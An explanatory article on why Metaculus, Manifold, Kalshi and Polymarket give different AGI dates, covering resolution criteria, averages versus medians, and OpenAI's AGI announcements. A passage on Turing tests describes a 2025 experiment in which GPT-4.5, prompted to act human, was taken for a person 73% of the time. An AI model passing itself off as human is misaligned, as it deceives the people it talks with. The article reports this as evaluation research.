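# Why forecasting platforms give different AGI dates, and how to separate definition from mechanism

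## What each platform reports when it gives an AGI date

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most intellectual work about as well as a person. There is no agreed stricter definition, which matters when comparing forecasts. Several websites publish running forecasts of when AGI will arrive, and journalists and researchers often quote four of them: Metaculus, Manifold, Kalshi and Polymarket. On each site, members of the public forecast future events, and the site combines their forecasts into one date or probability per question, called the headline figure. Each question also has resolution criteria, the written rules for what has to happen, by when, and who decides whether it did.

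The platforms' headline dates have differed for years. In January 2024, AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Prediction Markets*, a reference page on forecasts of human-level AI, gave a range of 2031 to 2038. By mid-2026, the range was September 2027 to 2046. People also see these figures side by side, which makes the disagreement look simpler than it is. Longterm Wiki's *AGI Timelines Dashboard* describes a public web page that charts Metaculus, Manifold and Kalshi together as forecasts of when AGI will come. The Kalshi line on that page is a percentage rather than a year. It shows the chance that an AI passes a Turing test (a test in which human judges chat by text and try to identify the machine) before 2030.

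### How each figure arises

Metaculus forecasters submit probability distributions over dates, running to about 2200, instead of trading as they would in a market. The site combines these distributions into a "community prediction" that gives more weight to recent forecasts. AI Impacts describes the site as a reputation-based system, where forecasters earn scores for accuracy and the combining model weights them differently. The headline date is the median of the combined distribution, the date with half the probability before it and half after. Metaculus also shows the two quartiles, which enclose the middle half. In September 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of 16 April 2027, with quartiles at 10 January 2026 and 19 May 2030. The distribution also placed 2.2% of the probability after 2200 and 0.1% before March 2020, which had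 already passed.

Manifold is a prediction market that runs on play money called mana. Users get 1,000 mana for signing up and cannot withdraw it as cash. The other side of a bet is usually an automated market maker, a program that sells shares at a price it computes from the shares it holds, so no other person has to agree to the bet. Under the simplest pricing rule, the program holds *y* YES shares and *n* NO shares, keeps the product *y* × *n* fixed, and quotes a probability of *n*/(*y* + *n*). Suppose it starts with 100 of each, so the quote is 50%, and a trader pays in 50 mana. The program turns that into 50 YES and 50 NO shares, which brings its pool to 150 of each, then gives the trader enough YES shares to return the product to 10,000. The trader receives 83.3 YES shares, leaving 66.7 in the pool, and the quote rises to 150/216.7, or 69%. When the pool is small, a modest sum moves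 the price a long way.

The AGI date people usually quote from Manifold comes from its market *AGI When?*, which supplies the date on a large clock on the site's AI page. Traders assign probabilities to the years up to 2049, and the market resolves to the year in which an AI system can pass a demanding Turing test. The clock shows the probability-weighted average of those years, although the market, according to its description, is meant to find the traders' median.

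Kalshi's contracts on OpenAI and AGI give a cumulative probability, the chance that the event happens before a stated day, rather than a date. Kalshi is an American exchange where people trade with dollars, and it files its rules with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator. Each contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Traders post offers to buy or sell in an order book, and a trade takes place when two offers match. If YES trades at 29 cents, people read that as a 29% chance. Kalshi also has professional market makers who must keep quoting prices, and a rule it certified under the Commodity Exchange Act relaxes the usual thresholds on position size so that they can keep doing so. Kalshi's odds now reach people who have never opened an account. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI is showing Kalshi's World Cup odds inside ChatGPT*, reported the first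 partnership between OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and a regulated betting exchange. OpenAI is therefore a business partner of the exchange where people bet on what OpenAI will announce.

Polymarket also uses real money and an order book, though its main site sends traders in the United States to a separate one. The percentage it displays needn't be a price at which anyone can trade. In November 2026, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, a market on the AI company's stock-market debut, showed 65.5% for one of its price bands. YES shares in that band cost 68.3 cents and NO shares cost 37.3 cents. An offer to sell NO at 37.3 cents amounts to a bid for YES at 62.7 cents, because the two prices must add up to a dollar. The displayed 65.5 is halfway between 62.7 and 68.3, so a buyer of YES would have paid nearly three cents more than the displayed figure.

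Very small trades can set such a price. Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?*, a log of trades in Polymarket's main AGI contract, records one user buying about 15 YES shares at 12 cents in May 2026 while another bought the same number of NO shares at 88 cents. Together they put up roughly $15, which goes to whoever is right. The YES buyer also sold the same number of shares at 10.6 cents, for $1.61. Larger trades surely happen in that contract too, but on an ordinary day the last price can come from a trade this small.

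### The headline figures, with dates

The table gives the headline figures for mid-2026, or the nearest available reading. Metaculus runs two AGI questions, one for a "weakly general" system and a harder one for a general system. Manifold's *AI Singularity (props)*, a much smaller market than the clock, has ten traders betting on announcements by AI companies. One of its items closely resembles Polymarket's contract.

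| Platform | Event | Headline figure | Date of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | First weakly general AI system | Median 3 September 2027 (quartiles 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029) | 26 July 2026 |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | Median 8 November 2030 (quartiles 26 March 2028 and October 2036) | 26 July 2026 |
| Manifold | AI able to pass a high-quality Turing test | Average 2046 | 9 May 2026 |
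| Kalshi | OpenAI announces AGI before 2028 | 29% | 17 June 2026 |
| Kalshi | OpenAI announces AGI before 2030 | 45% | 17 June 2026 |
| Polymarket, from Struct | OpenAI announces AGI before 2027 | 11–12% (recent trades) | May 2026 |
| Manifold | OpenAI claims AGI before 2027 | 12% | March 2026 |

As of December 2026, the forecast date for AGI is nine months, four years or twenty years away, depending on the row. Strictly, the Kalshi and Polymarket rows cover whether one company will say AGI has arrived, not whether it has.

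The dates in the last column matter because the medians move. On 20 June 2026 the Metaculus median for weakly general AI was 23 June 2028. Five weeks later it was 3 September 2027, nearly ten months earlier. The median for the harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020), has moved further. It was 4 April 2030 on 22 February 2025, October 2033 on 13 October 2025, and November 2030 by July 2026. Someone who compared another platform with Metaculus in October 2025 could reach a quite different conclusion about the gap from someone who did so in July 2026, even if the other platform's forecast had not changed.

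Manifold's clock has moved the most. It showed 2031 in April 2025, 2036 in March 2026 and 2046 in May 2026. A ten-year jump in about two months is unlikely to reflect a change in what a thousand people believe. The trader count was about 1,100 and the displayed turnover 1.1 million mana on both 2026 dates, so the jump needed little new betting. But averaging alone doesn't explain the jump. The scale stops at 2049, which traders treat as "2049 or later", so an average of 2046 requires more than half the probability to be on 2040 or later. Metaculus forecasters, by contrast, put only a quarter of their probability on general AI arriving after October 2036.

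### A comparison from early 2025

In early 2025 one forecaster compared all the AGI questions they could find on the four platforms. On Metaculus the median date for general AI was about mid-2030, with quartiles at the end of 2026 and in March 2039. The Metaculus figure for 22 February 2025 was close to that, at 4 April 2030. For Manifold the forecaster used a series of yes/no markets, which a single user had created, on whether AGI would arrive before 2026, before 2027, and so on. The probabilities were 14% for before 2026, 47% for before 2028 and 57% for before 2029. A straight line between the last two figures puts the 50% point in April 2028, a little over two years earlier than the Metaculus median.

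The forecaster attributed the difference to the resolution criteria. Metaculus's question required both intellectual and robotic skills, and robotics was lagging behind coding. Manifold's series only required a system that could in theory do any intellectual task a human can. An AI might well manage all purely intellectual work before anyone built a robot that met Metaculus's standard, in which case the Manifold markets would resolve first. The forecaster thought Manifold's wording was subjective but closer to what people mean by AGI.

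The Kalshi and Polymarket figures in the comparison were for a different event, an announcement by OpenAI during 2025 that it had created AGI. Polymarket gave this a 27% chance and Kalshi 24%. Both were well above Manifold's 14% for AGI actually arriving that year, but the figures can be consistent because a company can announce AGI without having built it. The forecaster suspected that OpenAI might make such a claim as marketing. OpenAI and its investor Microsoft had reportedly agreed to treat $100 billion in profits as the mark of AGI, but the betting contracts did not tie a public announcement to that threshold.

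The comparison used figures from about the same time and compared medians with medians, so neither stale figures nor a mixture of averages and medians can account for the gap. Kalshi and Polymarket, whose questions cover nearly the same event, differed by three points, while both differed by ten or more from Manifold, whose question covers a different event. This pattern would be expected if the event mattered more than the platform. But Manifold also differs from the other two in its money and its pricing, so the pattern doesn't prove that the event matters more.

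Whether Manifold and Metaculus disagreed in early 2025 depended on which Manifold market one opened. Manifold's yearly series had given a date about two years earlier than Metaculus's, but its AGI clock showed 2031 in April 2025, slightly later than Metaculus's date. The clock's date was later partly because it used an average. While it showed 2031, one trader commented under it that the probabilities for 2025 to 2029 already came to 62%, which puts the median in 2029 at the latest. Another commenter in the same thread thought the old gap between Metaculus and Manifold had closed, since both now gave 2030, and added that their definitions were different.

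Readers also can't simply repeat the comparison by going back to the yearly series. Its creator deleted their account, and a commenter under Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* asked traders what they thought of making the whole series follow the clock's Turing-test criteria. If that change had gone through, the same web addresses would now show forecasts of a different event.

### Seven possible causes and one number

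Several things differ whenever the platform does, and any of them could produce a gap between two headline figures:

- The resolution criteria. An announcement by OpenAI, a passed Turing test and a system with robotic skills are three events, and nothing obliges them to happen in the same decade.
- The summary statistic. Metaculus displays a median, Manifold's clock an average, Kalshi a probability. They are easy to mix up. Late in 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that Manifold traders thought it a coin flip whether AGI would come before or after 2036. A coin flip describes a median. The clock read 2036 a few months later, and that was an average, so the article may have taken one for the other.
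- The reading date. Ten months' difference can appear in five weeks, as it did on Metaculus last summer.
- Pricing. A market price is not quite a probability. There is the distance between buying and selling prices, and there is carry, the return a trader gives up by locking money in a contract until it pays.
- Aggregation. Metaculus puts stated distributions through a formula. On a market the latest price comes from whoever traded last, and large bets push harder than small ones.
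- Participants. Metaculus had about 1,900 forecasters on its general AI question and Manifold's clock about 1,100 traders, with no reason to suppose they were similar people. Contracts on company announcements may also attract insiders: The Information described companies scrambling to stop employees from betting on confidential information.
- Incentives. People play for a score on Metaculus, for mana on Manifold and for dollars on the other two. AI Impacts points to a difficulty peculiar to this subject, which is that a market cannot reward a correct forecast of an event that prevents the payout. Many people think human-level AI could lead to human extinction, and a trader who expects that has no financial reason to bet on it.

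A raw gap is one number, and one number cannot be divided among seven causes without further information. The early-2025 comparison makes a convenient example, because its reading dates and summary statistics already matched. Write *T*(platform, criteria) for the median date that a platform's users would give under a certain set of criteria. What the forecaster observed was

*T*(Metaculus, with robotics) − *T*(Manifold, intellectual tasks only) ≈ 2 years.

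Now add and subtract the date that Metaculus forecasters would have given under Manifold's wording. The gap becomes the sum of two parts:

[*T*(Metaculus, with robotics) − *T*(Metaculus, intellectual only)] + [*T*(Metaculus, intellectual only) − *T*(Manifold, intellectual only)].

Only the criteria change in the first bracket, which gives the definition effect, and only the platform changes in the second, which gives the platform effect. The term that appears in both brackets cancels out of the total, so the observed two-year gap is consistent with any value of that term. The robotics requirement might account for the whole gap, or the platform might. The requirement might also add five years while Metaculus forecasters, given the same criteria as Manifold traders, would predict a date three years earlier. The forecaster's explanation is a guess that the requirement accounts for roughly the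 whole gap. The guess is reasonable, since a stricter requirement can only delay the date, but the comparison doesn't measure the missing term, so it gives no estimate of the delay.

The same arithmetic applies when two platforms agree. If both give 2030 under different definitions, as the commenter on Manifold noticed, a definition effect and a platform effect of equal size may be cancelling each other out. Matching the criteria helps, but the dates can still differ. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* uses the same rules as Metaculus's general AI question. Its average was 2036 in April 2026, while the Metaculus median was November 2030 that July. The wording can't explain that six-year gap. It could still come from comparing an average with a median, the three months between the readings, Manifold's use of play money, or the fact that only 23 people had traded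 there.

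## What event each question is about

Most AGI questions don't share their wording the way those two do. To see how far apart they are, it helps to read each set of resolution criteria for the same five things:

1. The capability threshold. What must the AI be able to do?
2. The evidence. What would show that it can?
3. The judge. Who rules on whether the evidence is good enough?
4. The date. Does the clock stop when a lab builds the system, when someone tests it, or when the public hears of it?
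5. The default. What happens if nobody holds a test?

A forecaster on any of these sites is predicting a ruling, and a system could clear the threshold long before anyone can rule on it. People tend to read only the first part of a question, so they can miss this.

### The thresholds

Metaculus's weakly general question requires a single system that can do four things. The forum post *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* quotes them in full:

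- Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest that no longer runs.
- Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of puzzles about what a pronoun in a sentence refers to.
- Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
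- Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and controls alone, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The general AI question also has four requirements, and Metaculus specifies that at least some humans can complete each of them:

- Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask difficult questions meant to expose the machine.
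- Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people.
- Average 90% on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.
- Solve 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS with its first answer.

The system has to be integrated enough, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam question or report its progress while it builds the car, so four specialised programs bundled together would not count. But the car and the Turing test each require only one successful demonstration, and "sufficiently similar" demonstrations also qualify.

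The MMLU requirement used to include a minimum of 75% in every subject as well as the 90% average. The copy of the question that Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* stored on 15 March 2026 requires only the average. A model that scored 92% in 56 subjects and 40% in the last one would average 91.1%, which passes now but would have failed before. A chart of the median over several years therefore combines forecasts of two slightly different events.

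Manifold's *AGI When?*, the market behind the clock, requires only that an AI system be able to pass a "high quality, adversarial Turing test". Manifold points to two models for such a test. One is a separate Metaculus question on a difficult Turing test, in which the judges try in good faith to unmask the AI and the human participants try just as hard to prove they are human. The other is a wager on the website Long Bets, in which the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet that a machine would pass by 2029 and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet against it. The criteria are a draft, according to the market's description. A trader asked what "reliably" would mean, and whether fooling two judges out of three would be enough.

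The early-2025 comparison used a yearly series by a Manifold user called RemNi. The series defines AGI as a system that "can theoretically perform any intellectual task that a human being can", and lists reasoning, planning, abstract thought, learning quickly and learning from experience. It doesn't specify a test, scores or examiners for deciding whether a system meets this definition.

Kalshi's and Polymarket's contracts have no capability threshold. They depend on a company announcing that it has AGI, whatever the company takes that to mean. Kalshi's OpenAI contract resolves YES if OpenAI announces by the deadline that it has attained AGI, according to *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* by Solflare, a cryptocurrency wallet through which people can trade Kalshi's markets. Kalshi has a second, much stricter contract on whether any company will make such an announcement. According to Solflare's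 *When will any company achieve AGI?*, the company must explicitly state that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI, and "AGI-like", "AGI-level" and "near-AGI" don't count. At least two major business news outlets must also have covered the company's finances or profile. Polymarket's contract covers an announcement by OpenAI "or an official representative of the company" that it has created an AGI.

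### The five parts side by side

| Question | Threshold | Evidence | Judge | Date that counts | If nobody holds a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Turing test, pronoun puzzles, SAT mathematics, an Atari game | Success on all four | Metaculus | Public announcement of a tested system | Stays open, until 2200 if necessary |
| Metaculus, general AI | Two-hour Turing test, model car, MMLU, APPS | A demonstration, a credible statement by the developers, or a committee vote | Metaculus staff for the Turing test; the committee is the question's author and two AI experts | First public description of the system | The developers' statement or the committee can stand in |
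| Manifold, *AGI When?* | High-quality Turing test | Not settled | Manifold | Year in which a capable system exists | Unclear; "2049" includes all later years |
| Manifold, yearly series | Any intellectual task | None specified | Manifold's moderators, now that the creator has left | Creation and public announcement, both before 1 January | Needs no test |
| Kalshi, OpenAI | None | OpenAI's announcement | Kalshi staff | Day of the announcement | Needs no test; silence means NO |
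| Kalshi, any company | None | An explicit statement, checked against the company and about twenty other sources | Kalshi staff | Day of the announcement, which must follow the contract's opening | Needs no test; silence means NO |
| Polymarket, OpenAI | None | OpenAI's official information, or a consensus of credible reporting | Vote by holders of a cryptocurrency | Day of the announcement | Needs no test; silence means NO |

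The two exchanges settle doubtful cases differently. On Kalshi, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a staff member with good judgment decides whether events meet the criteria. On Polymarket, people who own a cryptocurrency called UMA stake some of it to vote, and the losing side forfeits its stake. Voters therefore have a reason to choose the answer they expect others to choose, which is usually correct but need not be. The sources a contract names can also conflict. ClearMarket's page *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* rates that contract's rules and flags them for naming several sources without saying which prevails.

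Metaculus's general question resolves to the first day on which a public report described the system and its capabilities, even if the judgment that the system qualifies comes later. Suppose a lab publishes a full report on a system in March 2027, but nobody runs the model-car test until 2029. If the committee then decides that the system qualified all along, the answer is March 2027. If a lab keeps a qualifying system secret for years, the question still uses the date of the first public report. *AGI When?* has no such publicity requirement, at least as written, since the system only has to exist.

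### An announcement can come before or after the capability

A company can announce AGI early because there is no agreed threshold it has to meet. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and people already disagree about whether existing models meet that definition. In January 2026 Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter edited by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, rejected the writer Dean Ball's claim that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. If informed people could disagree about this in January, OpenAI has had some freedom to choose when to announce AGI.

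A company can also make no claim about AGI. Manifold's *Will OpenAI say GPT-5 is AGI?* was a small market on whether OpenAI would make that claim when it released GPT-5. It did not, and the market resolved NO on 8 August 2025. That ruling was correct, and would have been even if GPT-5 could do every job in the economy, because the question was only about what OpenAI said.

The release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows how much depends on the wording of these contracts. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) collects the two statements that drew attention, neither of which named a definition or a test. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called the release the beginning of "the AGI era", suggested that people might look back on this period as the time when AGI was created, and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen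 Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, then declared that AGI had arrived.

Huang's statement shouldn't trigger any of the three contracts. He doesn't speak for OpenAI, and he was praising OpenAI's model rather than claiming that Nvidia had achieved AGI, so even the any-company contract wouldn't cover it. Brockman's statement is harder to judge. Polymarket's only requirement for the speaker is to be an official representative, which a company's president surely is, but "for me personally" sounds like an opinion rather than an announcement. Kalshi's any-company rule requires an explicit statement that the company has achieved AGI, and "we're there" is not quite that.

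Polymarket's fallback, a consensus of credible reporting, doesn't help much because the reporting conflicted. Kagi News' *OpenAI AGI claim intensifies AI safety debate* (2026), a digest of 6 September, reported that OpenAI said Astra had crossed the AGI threshold. A day later, 720 The Voice's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived* (2026), a radio station's report, noted that OpenAI had not confirmed this. On a strict reading, none of the contracts should pay out on these remarks, though Polymarket's comes closest. The remarks don't resolve the Metaculus questions, because an executive's opinion about AGI doesn't establish whether Astra can assemble a model Ferrari.

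### The end of the Microsoft clause

For years, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft also depended on what counted as AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the arrangement from 2019, when OpenAI said it would license its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Once OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft's commercial rights to its technology would lapse. The $100 billion profit threshold was one attempt to determine when that had happened. In October 2025 the companies replaced it with a procedure in which OpenAI would declare AGI and an independent panel of experts would verify the declaration. Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights until AGI, and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel's verification or through 2030, whichever came first. As late as February 2026, the companies jointly stated that the definition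 and the process were unchanged.

The arrangement ended two months later. In matching statements on 27 April, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) said that Microsoft's licence would run through 2032 and would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The statements don't mention AGI. Willison and The Verge, a technology news site, both inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the clause had ended. The inference looks sound, because declaring AGI would have no obvious effect under the new terms.

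The change affects OpenAI's incentive to announce AGI in two opposing ways. Under the old terms, a verified declaration would have freed OpenAI from Microsoft's exclusive rights, and that large reward is gone. The expert panel is gone too, so a premature declaration no longer risks a public rejection by the panel and a dispute with Microsoft, OpenAI's largest partner. OpenAI can now claim AGI for publicity without triggering anything in the Microsoft agreement. Kagi News reported that the September claim came as OpenAI prepared for a stock-market flotation that might value it at $850 billion, a time when publicity is especially useful. On balance, the change probably makes a loose, early announcement more likely and a formal, carefully documented one less likely. Brockman's remark fits that guess, though one remark is weak evidence.

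Some traders may have been relying on outdated information. Struct's copy of the Polymarket page from May 2026 includes a summary of why the market favoured NO. The summary mentions that the new Microsoft deal had removed the AGI clauses, but then gives the need for an independent panel as a reason to doubt an announcement. The panel was part of the previous deal, which had just ended, and the Polymarket contract's rules had never required one, so it was not a reason to sell YES shares.

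### Ways a resolution can go wrong

**Labs stop running old benchmarks.** When a company releases a model, it reports results on tests that are still hard. For Astra, AGI Society lists results including 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, but none on the Metaculus benchmarks. Such a model could almost certainly handle SAT mathematics, but the weakly general question also limits how many SAT exams the training data may contain. Labs rarely publish their training data, so even a perfect score might not satisfy the rule. The missing scores and undisclosed training data make the resolution date later. The delay should be smaller on the general question, where a confident statement from the developers can replace the missing scores and the date can be backdated to the model's original release.

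**The Turing test might not be run.** A trader on *AGI When?* asked when the tests would take place. Another replied that there were probably none planned, and that the best hope was for Kurzweil or Kapor to concede their bet. A third thought that Long Bets had committed to a test in 2029. On another Manifold market, *In what year will we have AGI?*, a commenter suspected that someone could already adapt existing models to pass the test under discussion, and pointed out that if nobody tries, the absence of a pass doesn't show that AI couldn't have managed one. The lack of a test also pushes forecasts later. It needn't do so on *AGI When?*, whose wording only requires a system capable of passing, so Manifold could resolve the market without a test. But traders are betting on what Manifold will do, and few people would expect it to settle its best-known AI market on a guess.

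**Developers train their models not to pose as human.** One trader sold their shares over this, arguing that a leading lab would have to build a deceptive model and that the date would slip by years while everyone waited for a less scrupulous developer. Another commenter, writing under the yearly series, put the delay at a year or two. A judge can also identify the machine by asking for instructions for making a chemical weapon, because the model will refuse and explain its safety policy.

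The refusal to pose as human pushes the date later, but probably by less than the traders feared. In a 2025 experiment that traders discussed on both pages, participants took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the real person 73% of the time when researchers had prompted it to act human. Nobody had to build a specially deceptive model. However, the conversations lasted only five minutes, and the judges weren't very good. As one trader observed, a judge who can't tell the difference should do no worse than a coin toss. Two hours with an expert would be much harder for the AI. But experts who know chatbots' weaknesses may ask such strange questions that they start rejecting the humans too. That would make the test easier for the AI, because it only has to be as convincing as the humans.

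When RemNi's account disappeared, traders had to work out what the yearly series now meant, and they discussed it for days under Manifold's market for 2026. One trader, who disclosed that they were betting heavily on NO, proposed adopting the clock's Turing test. Others objected that this would drop the requirement to learn quickly and from experience, which they considered the best part of the question. That requirement was unclear too. It could mean that the system had to keep retraining itself, or extensive note-taking might be enough. Another option was to require a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that can join video calls, send emails, write code and do anything else a person can do through a computer. Traders also considered canceling the whole series and returning everyone's mana.

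Whether the date moves earlier or later depends on which option wins. The Turing test could make it earlier, because it drops the learning requirement, or later, because somebody has to hold the test. The remote-worker standard would probably be easier to meet than the original, since a worker can be useful without learning much on the job. Cancellation would produce no date, and a trader who expects it has little reason to correct a wrong price, because the cancellation would erase any profit.

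**Someone clarifies the rules later.** A clarification in the comments of *AGI When?* led traders to treat 2049 as "2049 or later". Before learning this, one trader had bet on every year after 2025 and worried about losing everything if AGI arrived in 2051. The clarification made 2049 shares more valuable to anyone who expects AGI late or never, which pushed the clock's average later. Metaculus's edit to the MMLU requirement favored earlier dates, because removing a condition can only make a question easier to satisfy.

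### Too strict or too weak?

Forecasters have argued for years about whether the criteria in Metaculus's general AI question are too strict or too lenient.

Those who find the question too strict usually object to the requirement that a robot build a plastic car. A system that could do all the world's office work but couldn't control a robot arm would be one of the most important inventions in history, yet the question would stay open. *In what year will we have AGI?* leaves robotics out for that reason, and several traders on the yearly series agreed that physical tasks don't belong in the definition. A decent reply is that people use their intelligence in plenty of manual work, and a "general" intelligence should be able to do some of it. The requirement is also fairly modest, since the robot has to build only one car, once.

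Some critics consider the question too weak because each of its tests takes a few hours at most. An AI might pass an exam, solve coding problems, hold a conversation and follow the instructions for a model kit, but still be unable to work on a project for three months, decide what matters and recover from its own mistakes. One commenter on the yearly series said that neither the general AI question nor Metaculus's separate question on a difficult Turing test properly addresses long-term autonomy.

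Manifold's market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* will resolve when the Metaculus question does. It resolves NO if its creator then feels comfortable calling the system that met the Metaculus criteria AGI, and YES if the label seems absurd. As a rough guide, the creator will consider whether anything fundamental stops the system from running a company, developing medicines or fighting a war, or whether it only needs more computing power and resources. In April 2026 the price was 76% for "too weak". Only seven people had traded, for a total of 77 mana (less than a tenth of what Manifold gives each new user for signing up), so the creator's argument deserves more attention than the price.

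Both camps can be right, because the question requires more manual skill than most people's idea of AGI does, but less sustained work. The benchmark requirements also matter less than they did. A model with Astra's mathematics score is unlikely to fail an MMLU exam if it took one, so the general question now depends mostly on the car task and the two-hour conversation.

Critics have long suspected that many people on Metaculus don't read the criteria closely and instead enter the date when they expect "AGI" in their own sense of the word. If so, two questions with quite different rules could get similar forecasts, and comparing the rules would overstate how much the definition affects the forecasts.

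For forecasters who read the rules, the wording sometimes determines which of two questions should have the earlier date. If the car requirement is removed from "Will a system meet Metaculus's general AI criteria before 2030?", the question still resolves YES in every future where it did before, and in some new ones, so the probability can't fall and the median date can't move later. This reasoning works only when every future that resolves one question YES also resolves the other YES. If the car requirement is instead replaced with a requirement to learn from experience, some futures that resolved the question YES no longer do, while others now do, so the wording alone doesn't determine which version should have the earlier date. Most pairs in the table are like this, including any pair that compares an announcement with a capability.

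## Putting the figures on one scale

Comparing two forecasts tells us little, even if the questions are worded identically, when one is an average from March and the other a median from July. The forecasts need to be from the same day, use the same statistic, treat futures in which AGI comes very late or never in the same way, and have the same conditions attached. It helps to write every forecast as the cumulative probability of AGI by a fixed date, such as 1 January 2030, and to convert differences into years only at the end.

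### Averages and medians

In spring 2025, Manifold's clock read 2031 even though 62% of the probability fell on 2025 to 2029, because the clock shows an average. If that 62% was centred on 2027, the other 38% must have averaged 2037 or 2038. The median was 2029 or earlier, so the late forecasts had moved the clock's date at least two years past it.

Suppose a forecaster thinks five AGI arrival dates are equally likely: 2027, 2028, 2030, 2033 and a fifth date after 2033. The median is the middle date, 2030, no matter how late the fifth date is.

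| Late date | Median | Average | Average on a scale ending at 2049 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2042 | 2030 | 2032 | 2032 |
| 2062 | 2030 | 2036 | 2033.4 |
| 2092 | 2030 | 2042 | 2033.4 |
| Never | 2030 | None | 2033.4 |

Someone who saw only the averages might think this forecaster had become ten years more pessimistic, when four of the five dates hadn't moved.

The last column imitates Manifold's clock, which counts an arrival in 2092, or no arrival at all, as 2049. This cutoff can only make the average earlier, and in the 2092 row it does so by 8.6 years. The scale on Manifold's copy of the Metaculus general AI question runs to 2100, so the same beliefs could produce 2042 there and 2033 on the clock.

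An average on the clock's scale also only loosely constrains the median. At least half the probability lies at or before the median *m*, and the rest can't count as later than 2049, so the average is at most (*m* + 2049)/2. This means *m* is at least twice the average, minus 2049. For an average of 2036, that lower limit is 2023, which has already passed and so rules nothing out. By the same reasoning, with 2026 as the earliest possible year, the median can't be later than 2046. So when the clock reads 2036, the median could be anywhere from this year to twenty years away.

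*Metaculus and medians*, a forum post about forecasts of the 2022 monkeypox outbreak, objected that Metaculus displayed a median of about 248,000 infections when the average of the same distribution was about 1.7 million. The rare, enormous outbreak matters most to someone planning a response to an epidemic, and the median barely reflects it. A commenter replied that an average would be silly for the date of weakly general AI, and the post's writer agreed that the median is more useful for dates, though the tails still matter. Cumulative probabilities at several dates show the tails without letting them shift the other figures.

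### Late, never, and other conditions

Metaculus handles the tail differently from Manifold. According to Metaculus's guide for forecasters, a date question can have an open upper bound, which lets forecasters put probability after the last date and lets the question resolve as "later than" that date. On the general AI question, the last date is in December 2199, and in February 2025 Metaculus showed 1.7% of the probability after it. That 1.7% hardly affects the median, but an average would depend on an arbitrary year chosen to stand for "never".

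Samotsvety (2023), a forecasting group, published its members' AGI forecasts both as probabilities by certain years and as the years in which the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. One member gave 39% by 2030, 75% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, and listed 2034 as the 50% year and "N/A" for 90%.

If someone asks the same forecaster, "Assuming AGI arrives by 2100, when will it arrive?", the forecaster must divide every probability by 0.78, the chance they give to AGI by 2100. Their 39% chance of AGI by 2030 becomes 50%, so the median moves from 2034 to 2030 although their beliefs haven't changed. Readers can compare a conditional forecast with an ordinary one by multiplying the conditional probabilities by the chance that the condition holds.

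The effect can be larger on a market with several kinds of "no". Traders on Manifold's *In which year will a majority of AI researchers concur* bet on the year when most AI researchers will agree that a superintelligent AI exists. In a saved copy of uncertain date, the prices for the years up to 2040 added up to 51%, with 32% on "some year after 2040" and 4% on never. Most of the missing 13% was probably on another option that the traders discuss, in which AGI ends humanity before researchers agree. If all of that counts as "not by 2040", the median falls in 2040. Dropping extinction and "never" and rescaling the rest to 100% moves the median to 2034. A cumulative probability at a fixed date requires fewer such choices, because "late" and "never" both count as NO.

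Yearly prices can also mislead people who mistake them for cumulative ones. On Manifold's *In what specific year will we hit AGI?*, if AGI arrives in 2027, the 2027 option resolves YES and the 2028 option resolves NO. The market's creator edited the title to keep traders from reading the options as cumulative and bidding up the last one, "2035+". In such a market, the chance of AGI before 2030 is the sum of the prices for all the years before 2030.

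### When was the reading taken?

Old readings of Manifold's clock survive mainly in saved copies of its web page, and the date a copy was saved isn't always the date of the reading. One copy, dated December 2025, shows Manifold's average at 2032. In its comments, traders discuss OpenAI's o1 model, which was new in September 2024, and wonder what GPT-5 will be like. The copy shows a turnover of 650,000 mana, compared with 970,000 in April 2025. Turnover never falls, so the reading must be from before April 2025, and it probably dates from autumn 2024.

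The reading of 2046 has the same problem. Its copy is dated 9 May 2026 but lacks the February 2026 comments that appear at the top of both March copies. It also lacks the "Market context" heading found on other Manifold markets saved the same day. The 2046 reading therefore probably came first, and the average later dropped by eight or ten years, rather than the clock jumping from 2036 in March to 2046 in May.

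| Displayed average | Copy saved | Turnover in mana | Probable date of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2032 | December 2025 | 650,000 | Autumn 2024 |
| 2031 | 8 April 2025 | 970,000 | April 2025 |
| 2034 | 18 May 2025 | 980,000 | April or May 2025 |
| 2046 | 9 May 2026 | 1.1 million | Between May 2025 and February 2026 |
| 2036 and 2038 | 7 March 2026 | 1.1 million | February or March 2026 |
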